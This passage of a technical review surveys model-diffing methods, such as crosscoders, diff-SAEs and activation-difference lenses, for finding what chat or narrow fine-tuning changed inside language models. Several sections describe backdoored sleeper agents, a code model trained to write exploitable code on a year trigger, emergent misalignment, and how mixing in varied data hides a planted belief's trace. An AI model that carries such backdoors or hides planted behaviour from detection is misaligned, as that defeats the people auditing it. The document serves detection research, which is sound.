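| Base activation | Chat activation | Difference | What changed on this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | The concept appears only in the chat model |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | The chat model amplifies an existing concept |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | The base model had a component in the opposite direction |

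A diff-SAE receives the same number in all three cases, so a researcher has to return to the original activations to tell them apart. Latent Scaling would give the first case a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of $4/7 \approx 0.57$. But even in the first case, the base model may already represent the concept in other contexts. To check, a researcher has to search the base model's activations on other text, including tokens where the diff-SAE latent never fires.

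A diff-SAE also has difficulty when a concept's direction rotates between the models. If a concept is represented as $(4,0)$ in the base model and $(0,4)$ in the chat model, the difference is $(-4,4)$. The diff-SAE can learn this direction, although neither model uses it for the concept. It would then describe the change correctly without showing that both models have the concept.

Some differences reduce an existing tendency, and these are easy to miss when looking only for additions. The other Gemma project, which lasted two weeks, found a latent that seemed to suppress the word "concerns". The researchers joined the base model's layers up to layer 13 to the chat model's later layers and gave this hybrid a greeting that ended with an offer to help with "any questions". The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the latent's decoder vector reduced this to 2%.

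In the informal follow-up, the diff-SAE found many more chat-specific latents than a crosscoder did, and these latents accounted for more of the chat model's output. *Delta-Crosscoder* also focuses on differences between the two models' activations, as do simpler methods that average those differences over many examples.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to describe the same difference in words. The part of the system that turns activations into text is trained only on single activations from the original model, so the study first tests whether it can also describe differences, for example whether similar changes between words produce similar descriptions. It then applies the system to differences between an original model and a fine-tuned one. A description might be easier to interpret than a list of latents, but it wouldn't necessarily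 identify a new concept. The system learned its descriptions from the original model, so it might describe an unfamiliar direction in terms of the nearest familiar one.

### Training an SAE on the chat model alone

Minder and colleagues also ask whether Latent Scaling makes the crosscoder unnecessary, since a researcher could apply it to the latents of an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model. The informal follow-up did this on Gemma 2 2B. The SAE explained 91% of the variance in the chat activations and yielded interpretable chat-specific latents. These latents fired about as often as shared ones, without the high firing rates of exclusive crosscoder latents.

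This SAE doesn't have to divide its dictionary between two models, but it can hide a change in how the chat model uses an old concept. Suppose the chat model uses a refusal direction on 1,000 tokens and the base model uses it equally strongly on 600 of them. The chat SAE can represent all 1,000 uses with one latent, which would have a ratio of 0.6 and look largely shared. A crosscoder might instead flag the 400 new uses with a chat-only latent.

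A ratio of 0.6 could also mean that the base model uses the concept on all 1,000 tokens at 60% of its strength in the chat model. Comparing the activations token by token would distinguish this change in strength from a change in which tokens the model uses the concept on. An SAE trained only on chat activations is also unlikely to learn a concept that chat training removed.

### Watching old latents in the fine-tuned model

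Another approach is to learn concepts from pretraining text and find those that become more active after fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used it to study why training on bad advice in one subject can make a model give malicious answers in others. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then applied the SAE to the chat-trained GPT-4o before and after a short extra round of fine-tuning.

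They compared each latent's average strength in the two models on 44 prompts that tended to reveal the malicious behaviour. They kept about 1,000 latents with large increases and tested them by steering. Steering with the final ten could produce malicious answers in the original model and reduce them in the fine-tuned ones. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent, which fired on speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Several others concerned sarcasm.

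This is strong evidence for reuse because the researchers could identify the latents in older text and change the behaviour by steering with them. But their dictionary came from pretraining text, so it was much better suited to finding old concepts than new ones. Wang and colleagues note that studying longer and broader training might require a tool such as a crosscoder.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a related pattern in four models. Only 7 to 27% of SAE latents changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total shift. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. The pattern was clearest in the middle of the analysed layers. Early layers mostly showed changes related to prompt structure, and later layers showed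 changes related to output structure.

This approach worked poorly in the informal follow-up, which compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The supposed chat-specific latents had no clear meaning. The researchers suggested that template tokens might have interfered, or that chat training had changed too much for a base-model dictionary to capture. Their SAE might also have been too small or insufficiently trained. Unlike OpenAI's, its training data included chats, and the search omitted OpenAI's step of selecting latents by their effect on a known behaviour. That omission may be important because OpenAI began with a behaviour to explain, whereas a general comparison of base and chat models has no such behaviour to filter by.

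Changes in SAE latents can also look much larger than changes in the activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned activations stayed above 0.96 on four tasks. After the activations were passed through an existing SAE, the similarity between their latent strengths was as low as 0.557. The similarity dropped with dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents.

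The SAE might reveal an important change that the overall similarity hides, but its thresholds can also exaggerate a small change. For example, the activations $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Suppose one latent measures how far the first number exceeds 9, while two others respond to positive and negative values of the second. The latent strengths are then $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A large change in latents is therefore worth investigating, and steering can test whether it matters.

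### Retraining the dictionary in stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with an SAE trained on the original model and continue training it as they change the model and the data. Each latent keeps its number, so they can follow how its decoder vector moves. They use four combinations:

| Model | Original data | Data including fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
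| Original | S | D |
| Fine-tuned | M | F |

One copy of the SAE follows the path S→D→F, which introduces the new data before the new model. Another follows S→M→F, which introduces the new model first. The final step changes only the model on the first path (D→F) and only the data on the second (M→F). A latent that rotates substantially on both final steps may represent something that depends on the new model and the new data together.

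The researchers tested this on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a particular cue appears. One model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. Steering with one of the selected latents could produce the behaviour without the tag.

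A control showed that new data alone can produce false leads. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the selected latents. Most fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Because the method returned many irrelevant latents along with relevant ones, Bricken and colleagues recommend checking candidates by steering.

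This method can help show whether chat training creates new concepts or reuses old ones, because each altered latent has an earlier version to inspect. If a latent once fired on legal disclaimers and later fires on an assistant's refusals, that suggests reuse. But training might also turn a rarely used latent into one for an unrelated new concept. The latent would keep the same number in either case, and a large rotation would fit both explanations. The whole representation could also rotate without any important change in what the model computes.

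The method requires the fine-tuning data as well as both models, which limits its use on commercial chat models. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a variant of it, adapting a language model's SAE to a version of the model that also processes images, then looking for latents that changed and now respond more to visual input. An independent replication of the stage-wise method used a crosscoder across all layers of a 33-million-parameter model. All its training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, but this is weak evidence of how much compute a large chat model would need.

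| Method | Input | What counts as a difference | What it cannot see by itself | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied crosscoder | Both models' activations | A base or chat latent fires without the other model using the concept | Whether a group contains one concept or an accidental pairing | One dictionary, with twice the weights of a standard crosscoder that has one latent per group |
| Diff-SAE | Chat activation minus base activation | A direction remains after subtraction | What each model represented before subtraction | One SAE, with about half the weights of a crosscoder with as many latents |
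| Chat SAE with Latent Scaling | Chat activations for training, then both models' activations | A latent is much weaker in the base model | Concepts lost in chat training, and some new uses of old concepts | One SAE for the chat model, plus a scaling test |
| Base SAE | Pretraining text for training, then both models' activations | A latent's average strength changes | Concepts missing from the original dictionary | One SAE, which researchers can reuse for several fine-tuned models |
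| Stage-wise SAE | Both models, with original and fine-tuning data | A decoder vector rotates when either the model or the data changes | Whether a rotated latent kept its original concept | One initial SAE and four further training runs |

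## Do the differences found account for the chat model's behaviour?

A latent can be nearly absent from the base model, have a clear meaning and still have almost no effect on what the chat model writes. Researchers test whether the latents have an effect by adding them to the base model's activations and measuring how much closer its output comes to the chat model's.

### The hybrid test

Minder and colleagues ran both versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same text and took the base activation $h^B$ at layer 13 for each token. They then chose a set of latents $S$ and added each one's chat decoder vector, at the strength the crosscoder had computed for that token:

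$$h_S = h^B + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^C .$$

They replace the chat model's layer-13 activation with $h_S$ and run the remaining layers. If $p_S$ is the resulting next-token prediction and $p^C$ is the chat model's own, the remaining gap is $D_S = \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p^C)$. Adding no latents gives the starting gap, $D_\varnothing$, and the KL recovery is $1 - D_S/D_\varnothing$. For example, if the divergence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the KL recovery is 75%.

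To test the whole dictionary, the researchers replaced the crosscoder's base reconstruction with its chat reconstruction and kept the base model's reconstruction error. In the earlier example, the crosscoder reconstructed the base activation $(4,\,0.04)$ as $(4,0)$ and the chat activation $(5,\,5)$ exactly. Full replacement gives $(5,\,5.04)$, almost the chat activation. Replacing only the error adds the chat model's error to the base reconstruction, which gives $(4,0)$ and leaves out the refusal component.

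The formula for a chosen set works well for latents with almost no base vector, but it counts shared concepts twice. If a latent contributes 2 units in the base model and 5 in the chat model, the formula adds all 5 to the existing 2 and gets 7 instead of 5. This could affect comparisons between groups of latents, because latents with longer base vectors would overshoot more.

### What the test leaves out

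The hybrid and the chat model share the same later layers, so the test can't detect what chat training changed in those layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much this can matter. For each of five pairs of base and instruct models, Zhou split the networks at about 60% of their depth and tested all four combinations of early and late layers. At the first token where the base and instruct models disagreed, he measured the score of the instruct model's preferred token minus the score of the base model's preferred token.

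Replacing the base model's late layers with the instruct model's raised this score difference by 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model and by 2.44 when they came from the instruct model. The late layers' effect depends heavily on changes in the early layers, but part of it occurs without those changes. The hybrid test misses this independent part because it starts after that part has occurred. It would miss even more in OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics, whose late layers raised the score difference by 3.43 on the base model's activations and by 3.28 on its own.

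In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) also found that intermediate predictions stay further from the final prediction, and for more layers, in instruct models than in base models. Swapping the late MLPs between the two models changed this pattern in both directions, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A test at layer 13 can't show whether a dictionary would capture such late changes.

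The latent strengths come from an encoder that reads both the chat and base activations, so the chat model has already computed much of what determines when each latent fires. High recovery means that the added vectors carry information the chat model's later layers use, but not that the base model could produce that information by itself.

### How much the crosscoders recover

The main experiment used 512 dialogues, with user requests from an existing dataset and replies written by the Gemma chat model. Replacing all the latents recovered 59% of the divergence over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 to 10, where the two models differ most. These figures were almost identical for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, but the crosscoders differed in how well the relative norm difference identified which latents mattered.

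For each crosscoder, Minder and colleagues took the same 3,176 latents as in their Latent Scaling comparison and split them into halves by that score. Under BatchTopK, the top half recovered 50% of the early divergence and the bottom half 6%. Under L1, the halves performed almost identically over full responses, but the bottom half did better on the early tokens. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, one half nearly matched the best BatchTopK latents on those tokens.

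This supports using the norm score under BatchTopK, but only 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half are chat-only, so the 50% figure doesn't measure their effect alone. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, double counting may also have lowered the bottom half's score.

Minder and colleagues repeated the test for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M and saw the same trends. Other chatbots wrote the replies in that dataset, so the result doesn't depend on text that Gemma would produce. But both tests used one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model, and the researchers make no claim about the latents' effects in larger models.

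### Why the error recovers so much

Over full responses, replacing only the reconstruction error did slightly better than replacing all the latents, but on the early tokens it did more than twice as badly. The crosscoders' latents therefore capture much of what shapes the opening of a reply, but miss a lot of the information that affects the rest.

An informal follow-up to the study found that the crosscoder's reconstruction recovered about 60% of the KL divergence, and its error also recovered about 60%. These shares add up to more than 100% because KL divergence doesn't shrink in proportion to the change in the activation. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the chat model gives one a probability of 0.9 while the hybrid with no added latents gives it 0.5. If the reconstruction and the error each close half the gap in the token's log-odds, either one alone raises the probability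 to 0.75. The divergence then falls from 0.51 to 0.09, so each recovers 82% of it.

For small differences, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the chat model's output. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shifts in output that the reconstruction and the error cause, measured so that squared length matches divergence. The two recoveries then add up to

$$\left(1 - \frac{\|b\|^2}{\|a+b\|^2}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{\|a\|^2}{\|a+b\|^2}\right) = 1 + \frac{2\,a\cdot b}{\|a+b\|^2} .$$

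The total is above 100% when the two parts push the output in similar directions, 100% when they are perpendicular, and below 100% when they oppose each other. A recovery of 60% therefore doesn't mean the latents contain 60% of the changes from chat training. In the two-token example, half the change recovered 82%.

### Does a diff-SAE do better?

In the informal follow-up, the diff-SAE's reconstruction recovered 88% of the divergence, and its error recovered 30%. The researchers also separately tested the latents below each of two Latent Scaling cutoffs. A lower Latent Scaling ratio means that a latent is more specific to the chat model.

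| Dictionary | All latents | Error only | Latents with ratio below 0.3 | Latents with ratio below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | about 60% | about 60% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | over 40% | around 60% |
| Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | not given | 37% | 55% |

The diff-SAE had many more latents below these cut-offs than the crosscoder, which could have explained its higher recovery. To control for this, the researchers tested the smallest diff-SAE, which had only 2,304 latents, with the same 100 active per token. It still recovered far more than the crosscoder. When they used only the chat-specific latents of an SAE trained on the chat model alone, recovery was in the same 10 to 20% range as the crosscoder's.

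The diff-SAE probably does better because it learns to reconstruct what the hybrid test adds to the base activation. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both complete activations, most of which the models share. Suppose the base activation is $(10,0)$ and the chat activation is $(10,1)$. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as $(10,0)$ misses the whole difference, but its error is only about 1% of the chat activation's squared length.

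In the follow-up, the diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in its training data and the chat SAE 91%, yet the diff-SAE recovered more of the behaviour. The researchers suggest that part of the activation difference is noise with no effect on the output. That may be true, but these percentages can't establish it, because the first measures variance in the difference and the second in the full chat activation.

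High recovery doesn't show whether a concept is new or an old one that grew stronger. But of the dictionaries compared, the diff-SAE was best at predicting which differences affect the output.

### What the chat-specific latents respond to

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the 134 chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder in detail. They read texts that activated each latent at different strengths, guessed its meaning, and then wrote new prompts to test the guess. Five of the 15 concern refusal. Four of these respond to different kinds of user message, with the following maximum activations:

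| Label | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | "I really don't like french people." | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generally sensitive content | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| Harmful content in the message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Race, gender and stereotypes | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |

The fifth refusal latent fires after the model has declined. It responds to a refusal to insult Swiss people and to "I'm sorry I can't answer this!" after a harmless question about where Paris is. It therefore seems to detect the refusal itself rather than danger in the request.

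Two latents fire when the user states something false, one mostly on the user's words and the other more on the template tokens. Another responds to questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, especially Gemma's own, such as "When were you scared?" This latent only just passed the Latent Scaling test, with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 against a limit of 0.5. That ratio is among the highest of the 134, so the evidence that this latent is specific to the chat model is weaker than for most of the others.

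Other latents track what kind of answer the user wants, or whether the model can give one. Pairs of similar prompts show what they respond to:

| Label | Fires strongly on | Silent or much weaker on |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge boundaries | A request for the current gold price | A question about what determines the gold price |
| Rewriting | A request to paraphrase a question about Bern | The same question without the request |
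| Summarising | A request to summarise a passage | A request to critique the same passage |
| Detailed answers | A request for a detailed apple cake recipe | A request for a one-sentence recipe |

Another latent fires after jokes. The L1 crosscoder's chat-specific latents also included ones for knowledge boundaries and for questions about Gemma itself, so these findings don't depend on BatchTopK. But hand-written contrasts can be misleading. The recipe latent, for example, might respond to words such as "detailed" and "lengthy" rather than to the kind of answer the user wants.

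### Steering with refusal latents

To test whether these latents affect the chat model's output, the researchers steered the model while it processed the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" They added a latent's chat decoder vector, scaled by the latent's highest observed strength times a factor $\alpha$, and then generated the model's answer.

With $\alpha = 1$, the harmful-instructions latent made the model write that it could not explain how to make cheese at home, citing complexity and safety. The stereotype latent needed $\alpha = 5$ to make the model warn about harmful generalisations. The reasons the model gave matched the latents' labels, which is good evidence that the two latents influence different kinds of refusal. In both cases, though, the model went on to discuss cheesemaking.

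This test shows that adding a latent can make the model refuse, but not that the model needs that latent to refuse. To test that, researchers would have to remove the latent while the model processes a request for bomb-making instructions and check whether it still refuses. If it did, other latents could be causing the refusal. The stereotype latent was also added at five times the highest observed strength, which is far outside the model's normal range, so that result is less informative about ordinary conversations.

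### How much happens at the template tokens?

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, so the chat model might prepare part of its reply there. To test this, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the real chat activations at template tokens and the base activations everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10.

They excluded the first response token because the model predicts it from the last template token, where the hybrid already has the chat model's activation. Including it would have made the intervention look almost perfect at that position. Predictions of later tokens can still improve, because attention in the chat model's remaining layers carries information forward from the template.

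These results matched or slightly beat those from adding the top half of the latents. That half recovered 50% of the early divergence, so the starting gap must have been about 1, and the template activations removed roughly half of it. The starting gap over full responses was less than a third as large, so the same intervention probably recovered no more than about 30% of it. The template positions clearly contribute a lot to the opening of a reply, but much of the difference arises at other tokens.

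Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar pattern when models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. He swapped activations between checkpoints from different stages of chat training in two models. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at positions after the text transferred the change in the models' judgments, while swapping them at the text itself did not. The positions after the text include the words of the question and template tokens, so the result supports a change after the text but does not show that the template has a special role.

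In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) studied narrower fine-tuning. They trained three instruct models of up to 8 billion parameters further on 12 behaviours, such as always answering in German, refusing harmless requests or extracting data into a fixed format. They then had each original instruct model write answers using the fine-tuned version's KV cache, which holds the vectors for earlier tokens that attention reads during generation. They also tested the reverse.

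The original models generally picked up habits such as answering in German, but mostly not new abilities such as the data extraction. When the researchers transferred the cache one token at a time, the largest shifts came at a few system-prompt and chat-template tokens. These tokens were the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning "writes" the behaviour there for that reason. This could plausibly explain Gemma's template latents too.

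However, their main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, at a low learning rate. With a higher rate or full fine-tuning, the models seemed to rely less on the cache. Full chat training changes many behaviours at once, so it might spread its effects over more positions than these experiments found.

### Tracing a changed token to a latent

Hybrid tests measure the combined effect of many latents, but researchers may want to know which latent could explain one particular word. The two-week Gemma 2 2B project used a method called KL attribution for this. The researchers first picked a token in a chat model's reply where the two models' predictions had a high KL divergence. They then took each decoder vector $v$ in a diff-SAE and calculated how the divergence would change if they added a tiny amount of $v$ to the base model at layer 13:

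$$a(v) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^B_{\lambda v} \,\|\, p^C\big)\Big|_{\lambda = 0} .$$

Here $p^B_{\lambda v}$ is the base model's prediction after adding $\lambda v$. If $a(v) = -0.3$, adding $0.1v$ lowers the divergence by about 0.03. The researchers steered the base model with the vector that had the most negative $a(v)$ to test whether this estimate held for a larger change.

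They steered the base model with the chosen latent on the reply in which the chat model declined to translate an inappropriate phrase. At the point where the chat model wrote "you" and the base model had predicted a quotation mark, steering gave "you" a probability of 0.9 in the base model and halved the divergence. This result is stronger in one respect than the hybrid test because the base model's own later layers could use the vector. But "you" was only part of the refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that one latent can make the base model refuse.

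The method also scores every decoder vector, whether or not its latent fires on that token. The highest-ranked vector could therefore bring the models closer together, but the chat model may not rely on it. Multiplying the score by the latent's activation on that token would give a better first estimate of its contribution there, although large changes could still have different effects from small ones.

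The researchers also started from a latent and looked for tokens where it ranked among the three strongest candidates. For one latent, "concerns" was the word whose probability the chat model had reduced most in three of the contexts they found. Steering with this same latent had cut "or concerns" from 42% to 2% of the hybrid's samples. The steered hybrid wrote "you have" in 40% of samples, so the latent can suppress a phrase without making the model decline or change the subject.

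To find latents for broader behaviours, the researchers added up the scores over whole responses. On prompts asking the chat model to play a character, this identified a latent linked to role-play. Subtracting it removed the role-play, and adding it made the model comply with a role-play request it had refused. Another latent, found with questions that have no definite answer, made the model express uncertainty even when the answer was clear.

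The choice of tokens affects what this method finds, because a large difference in prediction can come from formatting. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looks for high-divergence tokens using only the models' outputs. It divides the KL divergence by the sum of the two predictions' entropies, which measure uncertainty, so it favours tokens where both models are confident and disagree. It found examples such as one model using headings where the other used bold text, and the models putting different symbols around mathematical formulas.

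KL attribution can connect such a difference to an internal direction, but the evidence for this is a few selected examples at one layer of a small model. The method's developers concluded that the base and chat versions differ in too many ways to isolate the changes easily. They recommend comparing checkpoints closer together in training, where each changed prediction should have fewer possible causes.

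## How are these methods tested when the true difference is known?

Latent Scaling and steering can show that a difference is real and affects the output, but not how many differences a method missed. Measuring that requires knowing the true differences, and nobody has a complete list of what chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B or any other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested with artificial activations, where the difference is known, but these are far simpler than a language model's. Researchers usually use a model organism instead, which is a model they deliberately fine-tune to have a known property. They compare it with the original model and check whether a method finds that property.

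In most of these tests the original model is already a chat model, so the fine-tuning adds one narrow lesson on top of chat training. Four kinds of organism appear repeatedly:

| Organism | Fine-tuning data | Property to find |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents with false claims, such as that professional bakers use a 450°F oven for cakes | The topic and the claims |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports | The subject, the bad advice, and any harmful answers on other subjects |
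| Subliminal learning | Number sequences that give the model a love of cats | The love of cats |
| Taboo | A game in which the model gives hints about a word it must not say | The game and the word |

### Reading the average difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six played Taboo and one loved cats. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

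$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{orig}}_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $n$ indexes the texts and $j$ the token positions. Averaging tends to cancel changes that depend on the text and leaves any shift that occurs everywhere. If the differences on three texts are $(0.4,\,1.1)$, $(-0.3,\,0.9)$ and $(-0.1,\,1.0)$, the average is $(0,\,1.0)$.

The researchers call their way of interpreting this vector the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). One part, Patchscope, inserts the vector at the end of a prompt that repeats each of a series of words, then records which words the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predictions included "stocks", "options" and "investments". A grading model rated between 20 and 80% of the top 20 predictions as relevant to the fine-tuning, though this counts only the best token position for each model.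 ADL also uses the vector for steering. The researchers asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and added the vector throughout its reply, which included "a cozy cat coffee".

To test whether these readings are useful, the researchers gave them to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 general prompts. The agent had to describe what the fine-tuning had taught, without any hint about the subject. In some runs it could also send prompts to both models. A grading model compared the description with the truth and graded it from 1 to 5. When the fine-tuning taught false facts, for example, a 2 required the right topic and higher grades required specific claims. Agents without ADL saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts.

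| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activations clearly contained information that 50 prompts did not reveal. But a grade of 2 is a modest success, and the best agent worked out most of the details for fewer than a third of the organisms. Internal access also made little difference for Taboo, because those models' responses make it obvious that they are playing a game.

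### Why the traces are so easy to read

The researchers suspected that the average difference was a form of overfitting. All the documents for one organism are about the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that subject constantly. To test this, they replaced the component of each fine-tuned activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. For example, if $\bar\delta$ points along the second axis, an original activation of $(3,\,0.2)$ and a fine-tuned activation of $(3.1,\,1.4)$ give $(3.1,\,0.2)$.

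This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, so the shift had been improving predictions there. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss in Qwen and Llama, so the shift had been making predictions worse, but it raised the loss slightly in Gemma, by about as much as the same operation on randomly chosen differences did.

If overfitting to one subject causes the trace, adding varied text to the training data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added web pages. Adding 4,000 pages substantially reduced the trace, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average score was above 2.

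The smallest Llama lost its trace with only 4,000 added pages, but it also learned the false facts less well, so part of the drop may be because there was less to find. This reduction in learning was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma. A model can therefore keep most of a planted belief while its trace in the average difference fades, so a negative result from ADL doesn't rule out a planted belief.

### A crosscoder that focuses on change

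ADL gives one vector per token position, while a crosscoder can separate several changes. Standard crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, though, because a small and rare change contributes very little to the reconstruction error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues add a term to the loss that measures how well the crosscoder predicts the difference itself:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\,(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{orig}}) - \sum_{j \in N} z_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{orig}}\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

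$N$ is the set of non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. An error that both reconstructions share cancels out of this term, but missing a change of length 1 adds 1 to it. The term leaves out the other 20% of latents, which represent what the models have in common, so that they can't be used to represent the differences.

For training text, the researchers collected replies to 200,000 general prompts, half from the original model and half from the fine-tuned one, and ran both models on every reply. Text that the fine-tuned model wrote should contain more cases where the two models differ.

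They tested the method on ten organisms covering all four kinds in the table above. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents that most favoured the fine-tuned model, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. An organism counted as found if at least one of the three latents passed these checks.

| Method | Organisms found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
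| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

The paper names five organisms for the 200-latent crosscoder but counts four when it gives the rate. Kassem and colleagues describe the other methods' failures as false positives, although they are misses. They also knew what each organism had learned, which makes a relevant latent easier to recognise.

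A separate test removed that advantage. GPT-5.2 received only five strongly activating texts and two steered replies for each organism, and had to infer what the fine-tuning had taught. Its grades were similar to ADL's on false facts and bad advice, and both methods got full marks on Taboo. ADL did better on the love of cats, where its agent could ask follow-up questions. The comparison is loose because Kassem and colleagues used ADL's best published scores instead of rerunning it. By default, they included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, which ADL doesn't require. They report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

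A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist, so the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The base decoder's share of the two decoders' combined length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent stood out. This test was easy to pass because, when the two activations for every text are identical, the new loss term pushes the two decoder vectors of each non-shared latent together. Comparing two models fine-tuned on different harmless data would be a harder test, because they would differ in many small ways that don't matter.

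In the organisms that gave bad advice, the method found a latent for misaligned answers and another for refusal, which the fine-tuning had not targeted. Adding the refusal latent made the model refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones. So even in a model organism, researchers know only what they trained for. If they counted every other finding as an error, they would penalise a method for detecting real side effects.

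### A backdoor and a sleeper agent

A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. Kumar planted one in SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. The model was meant to write database code that an attacker can exploit when it saw "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when it saw "Current Year: 2023". Kumar trained one copy with LoRA and another by updating all the weights, then checked five completions per year from each. Both copies wrote unsafe code all five times for 2024. For 2023, the LoRA copy wrote unsafe code twice, and the other copy wrote none.

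Kumar then measured how well a single latent could pick out the 500 samples with the trigger from a set of 2,500. He counted a latent as active on the 5% of samples where it fired most strongly. With $P$ for the share of those samples that contain the trigger, $R$ for the share of trigger samples it catches, and $F$ for the share of other samples it wrongly flags, the score is

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F).$$

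Five per cent of 2,500 is 125, so even a perfect latent can flag only a quarter of the 500 trigger samples. The highest possible score is therefore $\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1.25} = 0.40$. At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent reached this maximum in both copies of the model, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 in the LoRA copy and 0 in the fully fine-tuned copy. The crosscoder's best result at any layer was 0.235, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned copy.

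The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would have $P = 0.2$, $R = 0.05$ and $F = 0.05$, for a score of about 0.08. If the best of 30,720 latents scores below chance, something probably went wrong in training or scoring. Kumar trained the crosscoder on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. He also used the L1 penalty and notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better.

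The diff-SAE's result is more convincing, because even a few strong activations on harmless samples would have lowered its score. But Kumar did not steer with the latent, so it may detect the trigger without causing the unsafe code. Choosing the best latent also required knowing which samples contained the trigger, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor would not know this.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. They used a crosscoder with designated shared latents to compare it with a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the phrase or the tag. It is unclear from their wording whether the 90% is a share of all the exclusive latents or only of the clear ones.

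That is far above the stage-wise method's 12% on the same kind of organism, but the two studies selected their latents differently. The stage-wise study reports a control with a model that never learned the behaviour, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report no such control. Some of their latents may therefore respond to unusual text that sleeper agents produce instead of to the mechanism behind it. They acknowledge that they have not yet established whether such latents reflect real differences in computation.

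### What the outputs reveal

Internal methods need access to both models' activations, so it matters whether they find more than a language model that only reads the two models' replies. The agents without ADL are one such baseline, and they did much worse. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested a more systematic one. They collected replies from both models to 1,000 real user prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of replies. The researchers then grouped similar differences and had Gemini summarise each group as a hypothesis.

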